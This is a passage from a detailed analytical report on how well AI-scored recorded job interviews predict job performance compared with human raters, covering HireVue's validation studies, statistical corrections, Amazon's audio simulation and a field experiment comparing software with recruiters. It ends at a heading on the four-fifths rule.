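Liff and colleagues used data from four predictive studies and one concurrent study. A job analysis at each employer determined which competencies to score, and each person's AI score was their average across those competencies. The scores came from HireVue's general models, which the company had trained on ratings of other people's interviews.

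| Job | Competencies scored | Design | Performance measure | People | r (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Predictive | Revenue relative to marketing spend | 228 | .27 (.15 to .39) |
| Sporting-goods retailer, call centre | Five | Predictive | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer ratings, combined | 165 | .23 (.08 to .37) |
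| Insurance customer service, call centre | Five | Concurrent | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | .26 (.14 to .37) |
| Maintenance, large manufacturer | Safety and compliance | Predictive | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 (.09 to .31) |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Composure and problem solving | Predictive | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 (.09 to .36) |
| All five | | | | 1,124 | .24 (.18 to .29) |

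The confidence intervals use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation into a number z with a roughly normal error:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For the sporting-goods call centre, r = .23 has a 95% confidence interval of .08 to .37 (Fisher's z = .234, standard error = 1/√162 = .079). The score could therefore be almost useless to the employer or better than the average structured interview.

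The pooled correlation of .24 weights each employer's correlation by the number of people. Its narrower interval assumes that the true correlation is the same at all five employers. Even if that were true, chance alone would scatter the five correlations more widely than this about 93% of the time. Their closeness may be luck, but it could also happen if studies with weak results tended to be left out, and Liff and colleagues do not explain how they chose these five employers.

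Scoring more competencies did not clearly help. Scores on one question about drive for results predicted revenue with a validity of .27, compared with .23 and .26 at the two employers that scored five competencies. This fits the earlier evidence that HireVue's competency scores mostly reflect one general ability to answer interview questions well.

The safety score had the lowest correlation with performance, .20, and was also the least consistent when applicants repeated the interview (.51, compared with .80 for drive for results). Random error in a score lowers its correlation with other measures. If the safety score had been as consistent as the drive score, its correlation with performance would have been about .20 × √(.80/.51), or .25.

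### Limits of the five samples

Of the 1,124 people, 832 worked in call centres. Their job is mostly speaking clearly to strangers, which a recorded interview also requires. The only evidence that the scores predict performance in a different kind of job comes from the maintenance workers, and there is no evidence for nurses, accountants or managers.

The supervisors' ratings at two of the employers were crude. About 90 days after each hire, the supervisor answered a single question on a three-point scale from "not meeting expectations" to "exceeding expectations". A new employee may still be learning the job at that point, so the rating may reflect how quickly they learn more than how well they will eventually work.

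Rating performance on a three-point scale also lowers the correlation. If performance is normally distributed and supervisors put 20% of employees in the bottom category, 60% in the middle and 20% in the top, the correlation is about 11% lower than it would be on a fine scale. Under those assumptions, the .23 at the insurance call centre would have been about .26 on a fine scale. If supervisors put only 5% in each outer category, the correlation is about 35% lower.

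Two employers measured performance by revenue or a customer survey instead of supervisors' opinions, and the sporting-goods retailer combined supervisors' evaluations with other measures. But revenue also depends on which customers an agent gets, and customer ratings also depend on the company's products and prices.

The biggest gap is that nobody scored the same interviews by hand. We can roughly estimate how well human scores would have predicted performance from HireVue's other data, in which the AI score correlates .81 with the raters' shared opinion. If the AI score's .24 correlation with performance comes only from following that opinion, the opinion must correlate .24/.81, or .30, with performance. One rater's scores correlate .68 with the shared opinion, so they would correlate only .20 with performance. The software would then predict performance better than one recruiter and about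 as well as the average of two or three. This is a guess, because the software may also pick up signs of good performance that the raters miss.

### The correction for range restriction

When an employer hires people with high scores, their scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants. This range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and job performance, because random error makes up more of the difference between scores that are close together.

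If the employer hired on the AI score alone, the correlation among all applicants is

r_c = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired and U is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. In an influential reanalysis of hiring research, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), calculate that hiring the top half of applicants cuts the standard deviation to .60 of its original size. U is then 1.67, and a correlation of .24 among the people hired becomes .38 among all applicants.

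The correction is much smaller if the employer chose people by another method, such as a written test. Let ρ be the correlation between the AI score and the test, and let s be the standard deviation of the test scores after hiring, as a fraction of what it was before. Hiring on the test narrows only the part of the AI score that the two share, so the standard deviation of the AI scores falls to

√(1 − ρ²(1 − s²))

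If ρ is .50 and the employer hires the top 30% on the test (s ≈ .51), the AI scores keep 90% of their original spread, and the correction raises .24 only to .26. Sackett and colleagues found no two common hiring methods that correlate much above .50, so they conclude that corrections for indirect restriction should usually be below 10%. Restriction in concurrent studies is almost always indirect, because the employer hired the participants before the new score existed.

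This calculation accounts only for the narrower range of AI scores among people hired. If the test predicts performance in its own right, the correlation can fall further. People hired despite a poor AI score must have done well on the test, so many of them will do well on the job.

Liff and colleagues made no corrections because they had little information about how the employers combined the AI score with interviews and other tests. Their .24 is therefore probably too low for a full group of applicants, but the size of the underestimate is unknown.

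### The correction for unreliable performance measures

Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. The correction for such errors is the one used earlier for interview ratings:

r_c = r / √R

R is the reliability of the performance measure. If R is .60, .24 becomes .24/√.60, or .31. If R is .52, a lower estimate from an older review, it becomes .33. The corrected figure estimates how well the AI score predicts performance itself, rather than one supervisor's imperfect view of it.

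The .60 is an assumed reliability for supervisors' ratings, but two of the five employers used a different performance measure, and a third used supervisors' ratings as only part of its measure. The reliability of an average customer satisfaction score depends on how many customers answered the survey for each agent, which Liff and colleagues do not report.

Researchers do not normally correct for random errors in the AI score when they estimate its value in hiring, because the employer has to use the score with its errors.

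Corrections can change the result a great deal. An uncorrected correlation of .24 becomes .31 after correcting for a reliability of .60. Also correcting for range restriction raises it to .48 if the employer hired the top half of applicants on the AI score alone. A vendor that quotes a corrected correlation should therefore also give the uncorrected one and the assumptions used to correct it.

### Comparison with human-scored structured interviews

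Liff and colleagues compare their correlation of .24 with .32, the average uncorrected correlation for structured interviews scored by people. The .32 comes from Sackett and colleagues' meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), which included 105 such correlations.

*Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* reports a corrected validity of .42 for structured interviews, the highest of all the hiring methods in the meta-analysis. The figure for unstructured interviews was .19. Dividing the uncorrected figure of .32 for structured interviews by √.60 to correct for unreliable performance ratings gives .41, so this correction can account for nearly all of the increase to .42.

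A fair comparison is therefore .24 with .32 (both uncorrected) or .31 with .42 (both corrected). Either way, the AI score's correlation with performance is about three-quarters as high. Comparing .24 with .42 would make AI scoring look much worse than it is. The AI score's corrected correlation of .31 is also higher than the .19 for the average unstructured interview.

Older reviews gave higher figures for most hiring methods. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers had corrected concurrent studies, where range restriction is usually small, using estimates from predictive studies, where it can be large. Removing these corrections lowered the average validity estimates for most leading methods by .10 to .20. Critics have defended the older corrections, especially for cognitive ability tests. The dispute does not affect the comparison of .24 with .32, because neither figure is corrected.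 The same team's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, recommends that employers consider how much validity varies between studies as well as the average.

The confidence interval around .24 ends at .29, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap with .32. But the gap may have little to do with whether people or software do the scoring. The studies in the meta-analysis predate the spread of technology such as AVIs. Many human interviewers could ask follow-up questions and listen for much longer, whereas two of HireVue's five samples relied on a single recorded answer. Liff and colleagues suggest separating these causes by randomly assigning applicants to live or recorded interviews and having both people and software score them.

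Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, is more optimistic. He reviews research on machine learning in hiring and concludes that it predicts job performance as well as or better than existing methods. He compares the results with those for mental ability tests, whose validity he puts at about .20 uncorrected and .40 corrected. The uncorrected comparison favours AI-scored interviews, but doubling .20 to .40 requires the kind of large correction that Sackett and colleagues reject. His summary of the evidence on scored video interviews cites only Liff and colleagues.

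### HireVue's custom models

HireVue reported higher correlations, from .25 to .49, in an October 2021 white paper. These come from its custom models, which it trains on each client's own outcomes.

| Job | Outcome | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Safety behaviour | 710 | .34 |
| Call-centre reservation sales | Sales | 404 | .25 |
| Retail sales associates | Staying for a year | 696 | .29 |
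| Technology sales representatives | Sales | 380 | .42 |
| Flight attendants | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | .49 |
| Tutors | Clients' ratings | 6,345 | .35 |

The model with the highest correlation, .49, predicted hiring outcomes rather than job performance. Staying for a year matters to employers, but it does not measure performance either, because poor performers can stay too. The correlations for the remaining four jobs range from .25 to .42.

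A model trained on a few hundred people's sales can match those sales partly by luck. The white paper describes cross-validation as part of HireVue's method and states that its figures for agreement with human raters come from people outside the training data, but it does not state this for these correlations. The studies of drivers and retail associates also appeared in HireVue's 2020 account of a system that still analysed faces and voices, so they are a poor guide to its current software, which uses only words.

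### Amazon's audio simulation

*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* (Liu, McNeney and colleagues) describes an Amazon study that compared software scores and human ratings of the same recordings with job performance. Participants recorded spoken answers to five workplace scenarios. The scoring closely resembles HireVue's, although the simulation is not an interview. Software transcribes the answers, and BERT, a 2018 language model, uses the transcripts to predict the ratings people gave after listening to the recordings.

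In this concurrent study, 3,174 of 9,940 interns and recent graduates in professional jobs such as software engineering took part. The researchers asked them to answer as if they were applying for a job like their own. Participants had up to three attempts at each scenario, and their final recordings averaged 43 seconds. Forty raters with training in psychology scored the answers on six interpersonal skills and on decision making.

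Managers then rated the participants' overall job performance and, separately, skills similar to those in the simulation. The table gives the correlations for 290 people whose answers the researchers had not used to train the model.

| Score | Overall performance, human raters | Overall performance, software | Similar skills, human raters | Similar skills, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven skills | .13 | .12 | .14 | .15 |
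| Oral communication | .16 | .17 | .17 | .21 |
| Decision making | .10 | .10 | .11 | .13 |
| Cooperation and coordination | .14 | .08 | .15 | .11 |
| Number of words spoken | −.01 | −.01 | .02 | .02 |

The software predicted performance about as well as the human raters did, and neither did well. The software's correlations with performance ranged from .08 to .21 across the seven skills. Its overall correlation was .12, with a confidence interval from about zero to .23 in a sample of 290 people. Answer length was unrelated to performance, which is a reason to be wary of any model that rewards applicants for talking more.

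Each of these human scores was the average of five or six raters, more than most employers could afford, so the scores were also more reliable than most employers' would be. The paper's reported reliability of .91 to .94 is for an average of all forty raters. A single rater's reliability was between .21 and .29, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives roughly .57 to .71 for an average of five or six. The software did about as well as the average of five or six raters, so it would probably have done better than one recruiter.

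Liu and colleagues corrected the software's validity estimate from .12 to .23. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings, with a reliability of .52, raises it only to .17. The rest of the increase comes from correcting for range restriction and is far larger than the 10% that Sackett and colleagues consider usual. Amazon used a formula that also accounts for how the tests it had used to hire these people relate to performance. For the ratings of similar skills, the same method raised the estimate only from .15 to .21, and nearly all of that increase came from correcting for unreliable ratings.

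Two things may explain why Amazon's uncorrected correlations are lower than HireVue's. Amazon's employees had already passed a demanding selection process, so they probably differed less from one another than HireVue's call-centre workers did. The simulation also covered only interpersonal skills and decision making, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be too narrow. A software engineer's performance depends heavily on technical skill, which the simulation did not test.

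#### The gain over existing tests

An employer that already uses tests needs to know whether adding the AI score predicts job performance better, a gain psychologists call incremental validity. At Amazon, the existing tests explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and the tests and simulation together explained 5.2%, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. The correlation with performance rose from .15 to .23.

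The result is fragile because it comes from 135 people in one job and its p-value was .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a group this small, adding even a useless measure would increase the explained variation by about 0.7 percentage points on average.

Vendors can make such gains look much larger by reporting the percentage increase in the variation explained. Criteria's *Investment Firm Achieves Faster, Fairer Hiring with Async Video Interviewing*, a case study from a company that sells hiring tests, advertises a 99.2% increase in predictive power from adding AI-scored interviews to its tests. The share of variation explained rose from .129 to .257, so the correlation rose from .36 to .51, or by 41%. By Criteria's calculation, Amazon's modest gain would be an increase of 117%. The case study does not give the number of employees or the measure of performance, so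 outsiders cannot judge the result.

### Small studies and language models

University researchers have rarely been able to measure job performance. In Hickman and colleagues' study, for example, participants recorded mock interviews and did not go on to do the job.

The closest thing to a second validation of AI-scored recorded interviews is *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data* (Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on interviews where nothing was at stake, then used them to score the personalities of real job applicants. They could compare the scores with later supervisor ratings for only 25 people, and the correlations were weak to moderate and not statistically significant.

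With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .24, a study of this size would fail to detect it about four times out of five. An employer would need about 134 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts HireVue's. It is more worrying that Stevenor and colleagues' scores for every trait except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words applicants spoke. In Amazon's data, word count was unrelated to performance.

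No independent team appears to have repeated HireVue's analysis on a comparable scale, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a large language model's AVI scores with later job performance. Research on these models usually measures only how well their scores agree with people's. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), for instance, compares models' scores for interview transcripts with those of human resources managers.

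The closest test of a language model used typed interviews. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults, then used Llama 3.1, a 2024 Meta model, to score their personalities from the answers. Adding these scores to a personality questionnaire did not significantly improve predictions of job performance, but it did improve predictions of a few other outcomes, such as how often people helped colleagues. Participants rated themselves on every outcome, including job performance, so the study cannot show whether the scores predict a manager's ratings.

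Testing a current model may be much cheaper than building one. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some interviews with employees, having a language model score them and comparing the scores with the employees' performance. The method is meant to identify the competencies that distinguish strong from weak performers, but an employer with old recordings of people it went on to hire could check a scoring prompt the same way. It would need separate recordings to improve the prompt and to measure its validity, because a prompt can fit past employees by chance, just as a statistical model can.

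### Interview success and mental ability as substitutes

Many studies that claim to validate AI scores measure something other than job performance. Singhania and colleagues, for example, compared their scores for confidence, engagement and positive emotion with interview outcomes at three companies in India and China that were hiring product engineers. Two interviewed every applicant separately and made offers. At the third, staff watched the same recordings and rated each applicant's suitability. The correlations ranged from .12 to .52, and all but one were statistically significant.

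These results are not evidence that the scores predict job performance. An interviewer's decision is itself a forecast, made before the candidate has done any work. If both the software and the interviewer favour confident speakers, their judgements will agree even when confidence makes no difference to the work. Comparing the scores with the third company's ratings measures agreement with human raters, because staff judged the same recordings as the software. Singhania and colleagues leave on-the-job performance to future research.

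If recruiters in a study of hiring decisions can see the AI score, those who trust it will hire more high scorers, and the score will appear to predict hiring very well. The company personnel in Singhania and colleagues' study could not see the scores, so the study provides better evidence than a simple comparison with past hiring decisions.

Another approach is to predict a quality that other research has linked to performance in many jobs. The prototype in *Better job application systems* (Pentland, Wang and Twyman, 2025) predicts general mental ability, although the paper's full title refers to assessing "measures of job performance" from AVIs.

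An AI score that correlates with an ability test may still be a weak predictor of job performance. Suppose the score correlates .50 with the test, and the test correlates .30 with performance. If the AI score is related to performance only through ability, its correlation with performance is .50 × .30, or .15. An employer would then do better to give applicants the ability test. The AI score could still be worth having if the interview also revealed something useful that the test does not measure, but *Better job application systems* reports no job performance data that could show this.

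## Software and human raters judging the same interviews

HireVue's scores correlate .24 with job performance, while structured interviews scored by people average .32. These figures can't establish whether software or people judge interviews better, because they come from different applicants, jobs, questions and measures of performance. A difference in any of these can change a correlation by more than .08.

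Suppose a recruiter's scores would correlate .35 with performance if an employer hired every applicant and measured performance without error. In one study, the employer hires everyone and measures performance by sales, with a reliability of .80, so the correlation is .35 × √.80, or .31. In another study, supervisors rate performance with a reliability of .50, which lowers the correlation to .25. That employer also hires only the half of applicants the recruiter scored highest, which lowers it further, to .15. The recruiter judges equally well in both studies, but the correlation is about twice as high in the first.

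In a fair test, software and people score the same answers without seeing each other's scores, and researchers compare both sets of scores with the same outcome. Any flaws in the outcome measure then affect both. Amazon's study of recorded workplace scenarios met these conditions and found little difference between software and human raters. For interviews, the main evidence is the field experiment by Avery and colleagues, which followed applicants for a year.

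### Two sets of scores for 1,019 recordings

The researchers received 3,296 applications for their three technology jobs: 1,214 for web designer, 1,047 for programmer and 1,035 for content creator. They split the applicants at random, asking 667 only to confirm their interest, inviting 94 to a live Zoom interview and inviting 2,535 to record their answers. Within the recording group, they also randomised whether applicants recorded video or only audio, and whether the invitation named AI or the hiring team as the evaluator.

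About 40% of those invited to record an interview did so, which left 1,019 interviews for the comparison. Both the software and at least one professional recruiter scored every interview, regardless of what the invitation had said. (The software gave no score to 25 other applicants because their answers were too short.) The applicants had 6.3 years of work experience on average, and 38% were unemployed.

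The software was the interview platform's standard scoring tool, which scores only transcripts. The paper does not name the vendor, but the experiment's public registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (Avery, 2024), names HireVue. The scoring method also matches HireVue's published one, which uses RoBERTa, word indicators and ridge regression. The researchers work at universities in Australia, Britain and Sweden and were funded by the Australian Research Council. They thank Josh Liff, the lead author of HireVue's validation study, for feedback.

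Four experienced recruiters from an international recruitment firm scored the interviews. They learned the platform's definitions of each competency and used its standard scale, so they scored the same qualities as the software. They earned a fixed wage and did not know that software was scoring the same interviews or that they were part of an experiment. The platform kept the recordings on a secure page, so the recruiters could not pass them to an AI tool.

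Recruiters watched or listened to the answers, while the software scored only the words. Any difference between their scores could therefore come from how they judged the words or from the applicant's voice and appearance.

All four recruiters scored 100 randomly chosen interviews, and their scores correlated .66 with one another. The software's scores correlated only .43 with the recruiters'. If an employer advanced the half of applicants the software scored highest, about 36% of those advanced would be in the recruiters' bottom half.

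Random disagreement among the recruiters explains part of this. Dividing .43 by √.66, the correction used earlier for HireVue's raters, gives a correlation of .53 between the software and the recruiters' shared opinion. The equivalent figure for HireVue's own raters was .81. The software had learned from people HireVue trained, and it evidently learned a standard for good answers that these recruiters only partly shared. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* (Avery, Ip and colleagues), an earlier summary of the experiment by the same researchers, reported that recruiters gave relatively higher scores than the software to more qualified applicants.

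### What the scores predicted a year later

About a year after the applications, the researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn and found profiles for 835 of the 1,019. People with and without a profile had almost identical average scores from both judges. The researchers recorded three outcomes:

- whether the person's job title or employer had changed;
- whether a person who had been unemployed now had a job;
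- whether the person's latest title was senior, meaning at least 7 on a scale from 1 (intern) to 11 (chief executive).

The table shows how much the probability of each outcome rises when a score is one standard deviation higher. A slope of .072 means a rise of 7.2 percentage points. The correlations are calculated from the slopes, and the last column comes from models that include both scores at once.

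| Outcome | Software: slope | Recruiters: slope | Software: correlation | Recruiters: correlation | Software's slope minus recruiters', both in one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | .072 | .039 | .14 | .08 | .058 (p ≈ .08) |
| Unemployed to employed | .079 | .012 | .16 | .02 | .108 (p ≈ .05) |
| Senior title | .061 | −.012 | .12 | −.02 | .118 (p < .01) |

About 44% of the applicants had a new job or role. By these slopes, the rate was 51% for people one standard deviation above the average software score and 37% for people one standard deviation below it, compared with 48% and 40% for the recruiters' scores. The software's score explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%, so both were weak predictors of whether an applicant would find one in the next year.

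In their text, Avery and colleagues give the software's slope for a new job as .095 instead of .072. The larger number is probably the slope per raw point of score. They also write that the software's slope is more than double the others, but in the table it is 1.8 times the recruiters' slope.

When the researchers put both scores into one model, the software's slope for predicting a new job barely changed (.068), while the recruiters' fell to .009. An employer that already had the software's score would have learned almost nothing more about these outcomes from a recruiter's score.

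A résumé-screening tool also did better than the recruiters. Among people who recorded an interview, its score predicted a new job with a slope of .054, although the tool did not use the interview. Combining it with the interview software improved the prediction, and together the two explained 3% of the variation. The résumé score was unrelated to senior titles, even though a résumé lists past jobs, probably because the tool rates how well a person fits the advertised vacancy.

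### How much the career results can bear

Avery and colleagues conclude that the software predicts labour-market success better than human recruiters do. That is the most natural reading of their tables, but they state it more strongly than the evidence supports.

None of the outcomes measures job performance, and nobody observed these people at work. Getting a new job depends on other employers' decisions, how hard the person looked and whether they wanted to move. Someone who lost a job and took a worse one counts as a success, while someone who stayed because their employer offered a raise counts as a failure.

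The new-job measure may also favour the software because many other employers used the same tool. An applicant who scored well with it once would probably score well again and might get hired because of the score. But human recruiters and managers still make most hiring decisions, so recruiters' scores should have an advantage in predicting whom other recruiters will hire. The software's scores still predicted this better, which makes their lead more impressive. These data can't separate the two effects.

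The gap between the software and the human raters is largest for senior job titles, but this is the weakest measure. The researchers used each person's latest title, so a manager who applied unsuccessfully and stayed in the same job counts as senior. The software may simply have given higher scores to people who already had senior jobs, perhaps because they had better examples to talk about. Once the researchers controlled for experience, education, employment status and type of job, the relationship between the software's scores and seniority weakened and was significant only at the 10% level. They also had not preregistered seniority as an outcome.

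The paper describes the other two outcomes as pre-registered. In the public part of the registration, drop-out is the main outcome, evaluation scores are a secondary one, and the comparison of judges is to have a separate plan. The rest is not public, so outsiders cannot check everything the researchers committed to before they saw the data.

The gap between the judges is not significant at the usual 5% level for either outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the new-job gap runs from −.007 to .123, so it just includes zero. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, so the researchers repeated the analysis with people who had recently reacted to a post there. The new-job gap was again significant only at the 10% level, and the employment gap was no longer significant even at that level. The repeat analysis covers 399 people and the original only 290, so the second group can't be a subset of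 the first. The two samples must differ in some way that Avery and colleagues do not explain.

The human ratings came from four recruiters at one firm. The statistical tests account for chance in which applicants took part, but not in which recruiters did. The chart of rating times uses the label IST. If that means Indian Standard Time, the recruiters were probably in India, judging Americans' stories about American workplaces, and an employer's own staff might do better. The recruiters also had nothing at stake, whereas a hiring manager has to work with the person chosen.

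Most applicants had only one recruiter's score, but this explains little of the software's lead. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging four recruiters' scores would raise their reliability from .66 to .89. Their correlation with a new job would then rise by a factor of √(.89/.66), from .08 to about .09, still well below the software's .14. If the software's lead is real, it comes from something the recruiters had in common.

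### Possible reasons for the recruiters' weaker results

The researchers looked for an explanation in three known errors of human judgement: anchoring, tiredness and compressed ratings. Their data give some support to each, but other explanations fit too.

#### The first answer

Anchoring is the tendency for early information to pull later judgements towards it. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above .80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with .49 to .56 for the software. The later answers also barely improved the recruiters' prediction of who would find a new job, while each extra answer improved the software's.

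If the recruiters had anchored on the first answer, its score should correlate more strongly with the later scores than those do with one another. But the later scores correlated above .83 with one another, which fits a general impression of the applicant (a halo effect) at least as well as it fits anchoring. The recruiters also saw or heard the same person on all five questions, so a pleasant voice could raise every score. Differences in strictness between recruiters would also make the scores correlate, because a harsh recruiter marks down all five answers.

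The evidence from later answers is also weak. The five software scores together explain only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and four useless scores added to a model for 800 people would explain an extra 0.5% by chance.

Employers can reduce anchoring and halo effects by having a recruiter score every applicant's first answer before moving on to the second, or by giving each question to a different recruiter. HireVue's raters worked on one competency at a time, so unlike these recruiters, they never formed a running impression of a whole interview.

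#### Time of day

Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, in random order. Their scores were low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. This pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between recruiters.

The software's scores do not vary with the hour at which a recruiter rated the same interviews. This indicates that applicants were of similar quality at all times of day, so the drift in the recruiters' ratings must come from the recruiters themselves. It does not show that the software scores consistently throughout the day, because the software did not score the interviews at those hours.

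Recruiters' scores also became worse at predicting whether candidates got a new job as the day went on, which Avery and colleagues attribute to noisier judgement. This finding is less secure because the scores were only weakly related to getting a new job overall, and dividing that relationship by hour leaves very little to measure. Recruiters who worked late may also have been worse judges at any hour.

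#### Bunched ratings

Recruiters often avoid extreme scores, which makes applicants harder to tell apart. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale. The distribution of their scores had spikes, while the software's scores formed a smooth bell curve.

The recruiters' scores were spread more widely than the software's, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 compared with 0.7 to 0.8. These figures come from dividing the gaps between groups of applicants in raw points by the same gaps in standard deviations, both of which the paper reports. If the software's scores are normally distributed around their average of 2.9, about 44% lie between 2 and 3, so by this measure the software bunches applicants nearly as much as the recruiters do. The spikes in the recruiters' scores probably arise because people give whole or half points, while a model gives decimals.

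Moving every score towards the middle by the same proportion would not change a correlation. Bunched scores do harm only when applicants who differ end up tied. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters who used more of the scale predicted outcomes better, but they warn that this finding is based on very few evaluators.

*The Interview Trap* (Morales and López, 2026) reviews 19 articles on interviewers' biases and recommends refresher training and the use of recordings, which limit the effect of selective memory. The recruiters in the experiment already had recordings, common definitions and a scoring scale, but their ratings still showed these patterns, which may or may not be errors.

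### Formulas against expert judgement

Long before software scored interviews, research on expert judgement gave reason to expect it to do well. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, now often called holistic, people think the facts over informally and sometimes discuss them. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. A manager who reads an applicant's test scores and interview ratings and then decides is using the holistic method, while one who adds up the same scores with fixed weights is using the mechanical method.

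In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. The mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in the rest their advantage was small or absent.

Formulas had a larger advantage over experts in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. They included a study only if the formula and the experts predicted the same outcome from the same information, and they left out formulas for which researchers had chosen the predictors after seeing the results. They also lowered the formulas' correlations to correct for weights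 that fit one sample by chance. Formulas still predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts did, including experts who knew the job and the organisation.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inconsistency. An expert who usually gives test scores twice the weight of interview ratings will sometimes reverse the weights for a particular applicant, and these departures rarely help. As a result, a formula that consistently applies an expert's usual weights tends to predict better than the expert.

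The arithmetic is simple. Let m be the correlation between the imitating formula and performance, and let s be the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula. The expert's departures from the formula make up the rest of the judgement. If those departures have a correlation of c with performance, the expert's own correlation with performance is

sm + c√(1 − s²)

Suppose m is .24 and s is .80. If the departures are pure noise, c is 0 and the expert's correlation is .19. c has to reach .08 for the expert to match the formula. An expert's special insights therefore don't need to be very accurate to be worth keeping, but Kuncel and colleagues report that in earlier research their value was usually zero or very small.

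HireVue's software is a formula that imitates human raters, so this research gives good reason to expect it to outperform an individual rater it learned from. The research is a weaker guide to how the software compares with the four recruiters in the experiment, because the software never learned from them. Most of the formulas in this research also had an easier task, which was to combine a few numbers, such as test scores and ratings, that somebody had already collected. Interview-scoring software must first extract the numbers from speech, and Kuncel and colleagues regard people as good at gathering information but poor at combining it.

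### What happens when people can overrule the formula

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) write that combining information by a fixed rule matches or outperforms holistic judgement in hiring and education, yet practitioners seldom do it. Many prefer to see a score and then decide for themselves.

In an experiment reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Опыт уступил алгоритму* (2026), 261 students and 269 hiring professionals predicted the performance of 30 people whom a company had hired to sell airline tickets. Participants saw each person's cognitive test score, conscientiousness score and interview rating. The researchers compared the predictions with managers' ratings three months after hiring.

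Some participants first divided 100 points among the three measures to set how much each should count. A program used these weights to calculate a score for each candidate, which participants could accept or replace with their own. Seeing the calculated score made both students and professionals slightly more accurate, although they often replaced it. They would have been more accurate still if they had always accepted it, even though they had chosen the weights themselves. Of the students who saw the calculated scores, 71% were more accurate than the average professional who worked without them.

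The same thing seems to happen in real hiring. *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates* (Human Resources Online) describes American research on 15 companies and more than 300,000 hires in low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule a job test's recommendations, but the people they hired when they did so left sooner than those the test recommended. The sample is large, but length of stay is only one part of job performance.

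These results suggest that when an employer shows recruiters an AI score next to the recording, the recruiters lose some of the score's value each time they depart from it. This holds only where the score is better than the recruiter's own judgment. A recruiter who notices that the transcript has garbled an applicant's answer should overrule the software.

### Other comparisons on the same material

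Researchers have also compared software and human raters on written answers. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026) covers assessment centres, where applicants for leadership jobs respond to simulated business problems. The researchers trained a model on 33 million words of past responses. Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, reports that the model and three assessors, each with more than 30 years of experience, then scored the same 1,168 applicants from 52 organisations. Their overall scores correlated at .63, well above the .43 in the interview experiment. One likely reason for the higher correlation is that the model and the assessors read exactly the same text.

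The study reports correlations of .51 to .54 with outcomes, several times higher than those in the LinkedIn data. One of the samples behind its career results had only 80 leaders, all from one manufacturer. With a sample that small, a correlation of .51 has a 95% confidence interval from about .33 to .66. The lead author works at Evalex, an assessment firm. The software used a wider range of scores than the assessors in this study but not in the interview experiment, so bunched ratings may be a problem for some human raters and not for others.

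Human recruiters judged all the interviews in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with an AI voice agent, so it can't show whether software judges interviews as well as people do. *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by the agent were more likely to get an offer, start the job and stay for up to four months, with no difference in productivity. The agent covered the 14 required topics more consistently, which suggests that software can also help with gathering information, which Kuncel and colleagues thought people did well.

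An employer could run the missing comparison itself. It would have software and recruiters score the same recordings, keep both sets of scores from the managers who hire and supervise, and compare them with performance a year later. The difficulty is the number of people. When two judges' scores correlate ρ with each other, and r₁ and r₂ with performance, the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

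n = 2(1 − ρ) × 7.8 / (r₁ − r₂)²

This approximation works when r₁ and r₂ are both small. For the gap Avery and colleagues found for new jobs, with ρ at .43, it gives a sample of about 2,000 people, and they had 792. Very few employers hire 2,000 people for the same job and measure everyone's performance the same way, so an answer will probably have to come from a vendor or from several large employers that pool their records.

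## Differences between groups of applicants and what the law requires

In the field experiment by Avery and colleagues, men made up 59% of the applicants who recorded an interview, 42% of the software's top tenth and 63% of the recruiters' top tenth. These figures alone can't show whether the software or the recruiters were biased, because people use "bias" for several different measurements.

A score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, usually given in standard deviations as a standardised difference (d). A selection-rate gap is the difference between the shares of two groups that an employer advances or hires. Predictive bias means that applicants from different groups who have the same score perform differently on the job, on average. Any of these can occur without the others.

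### The four-fifths rule

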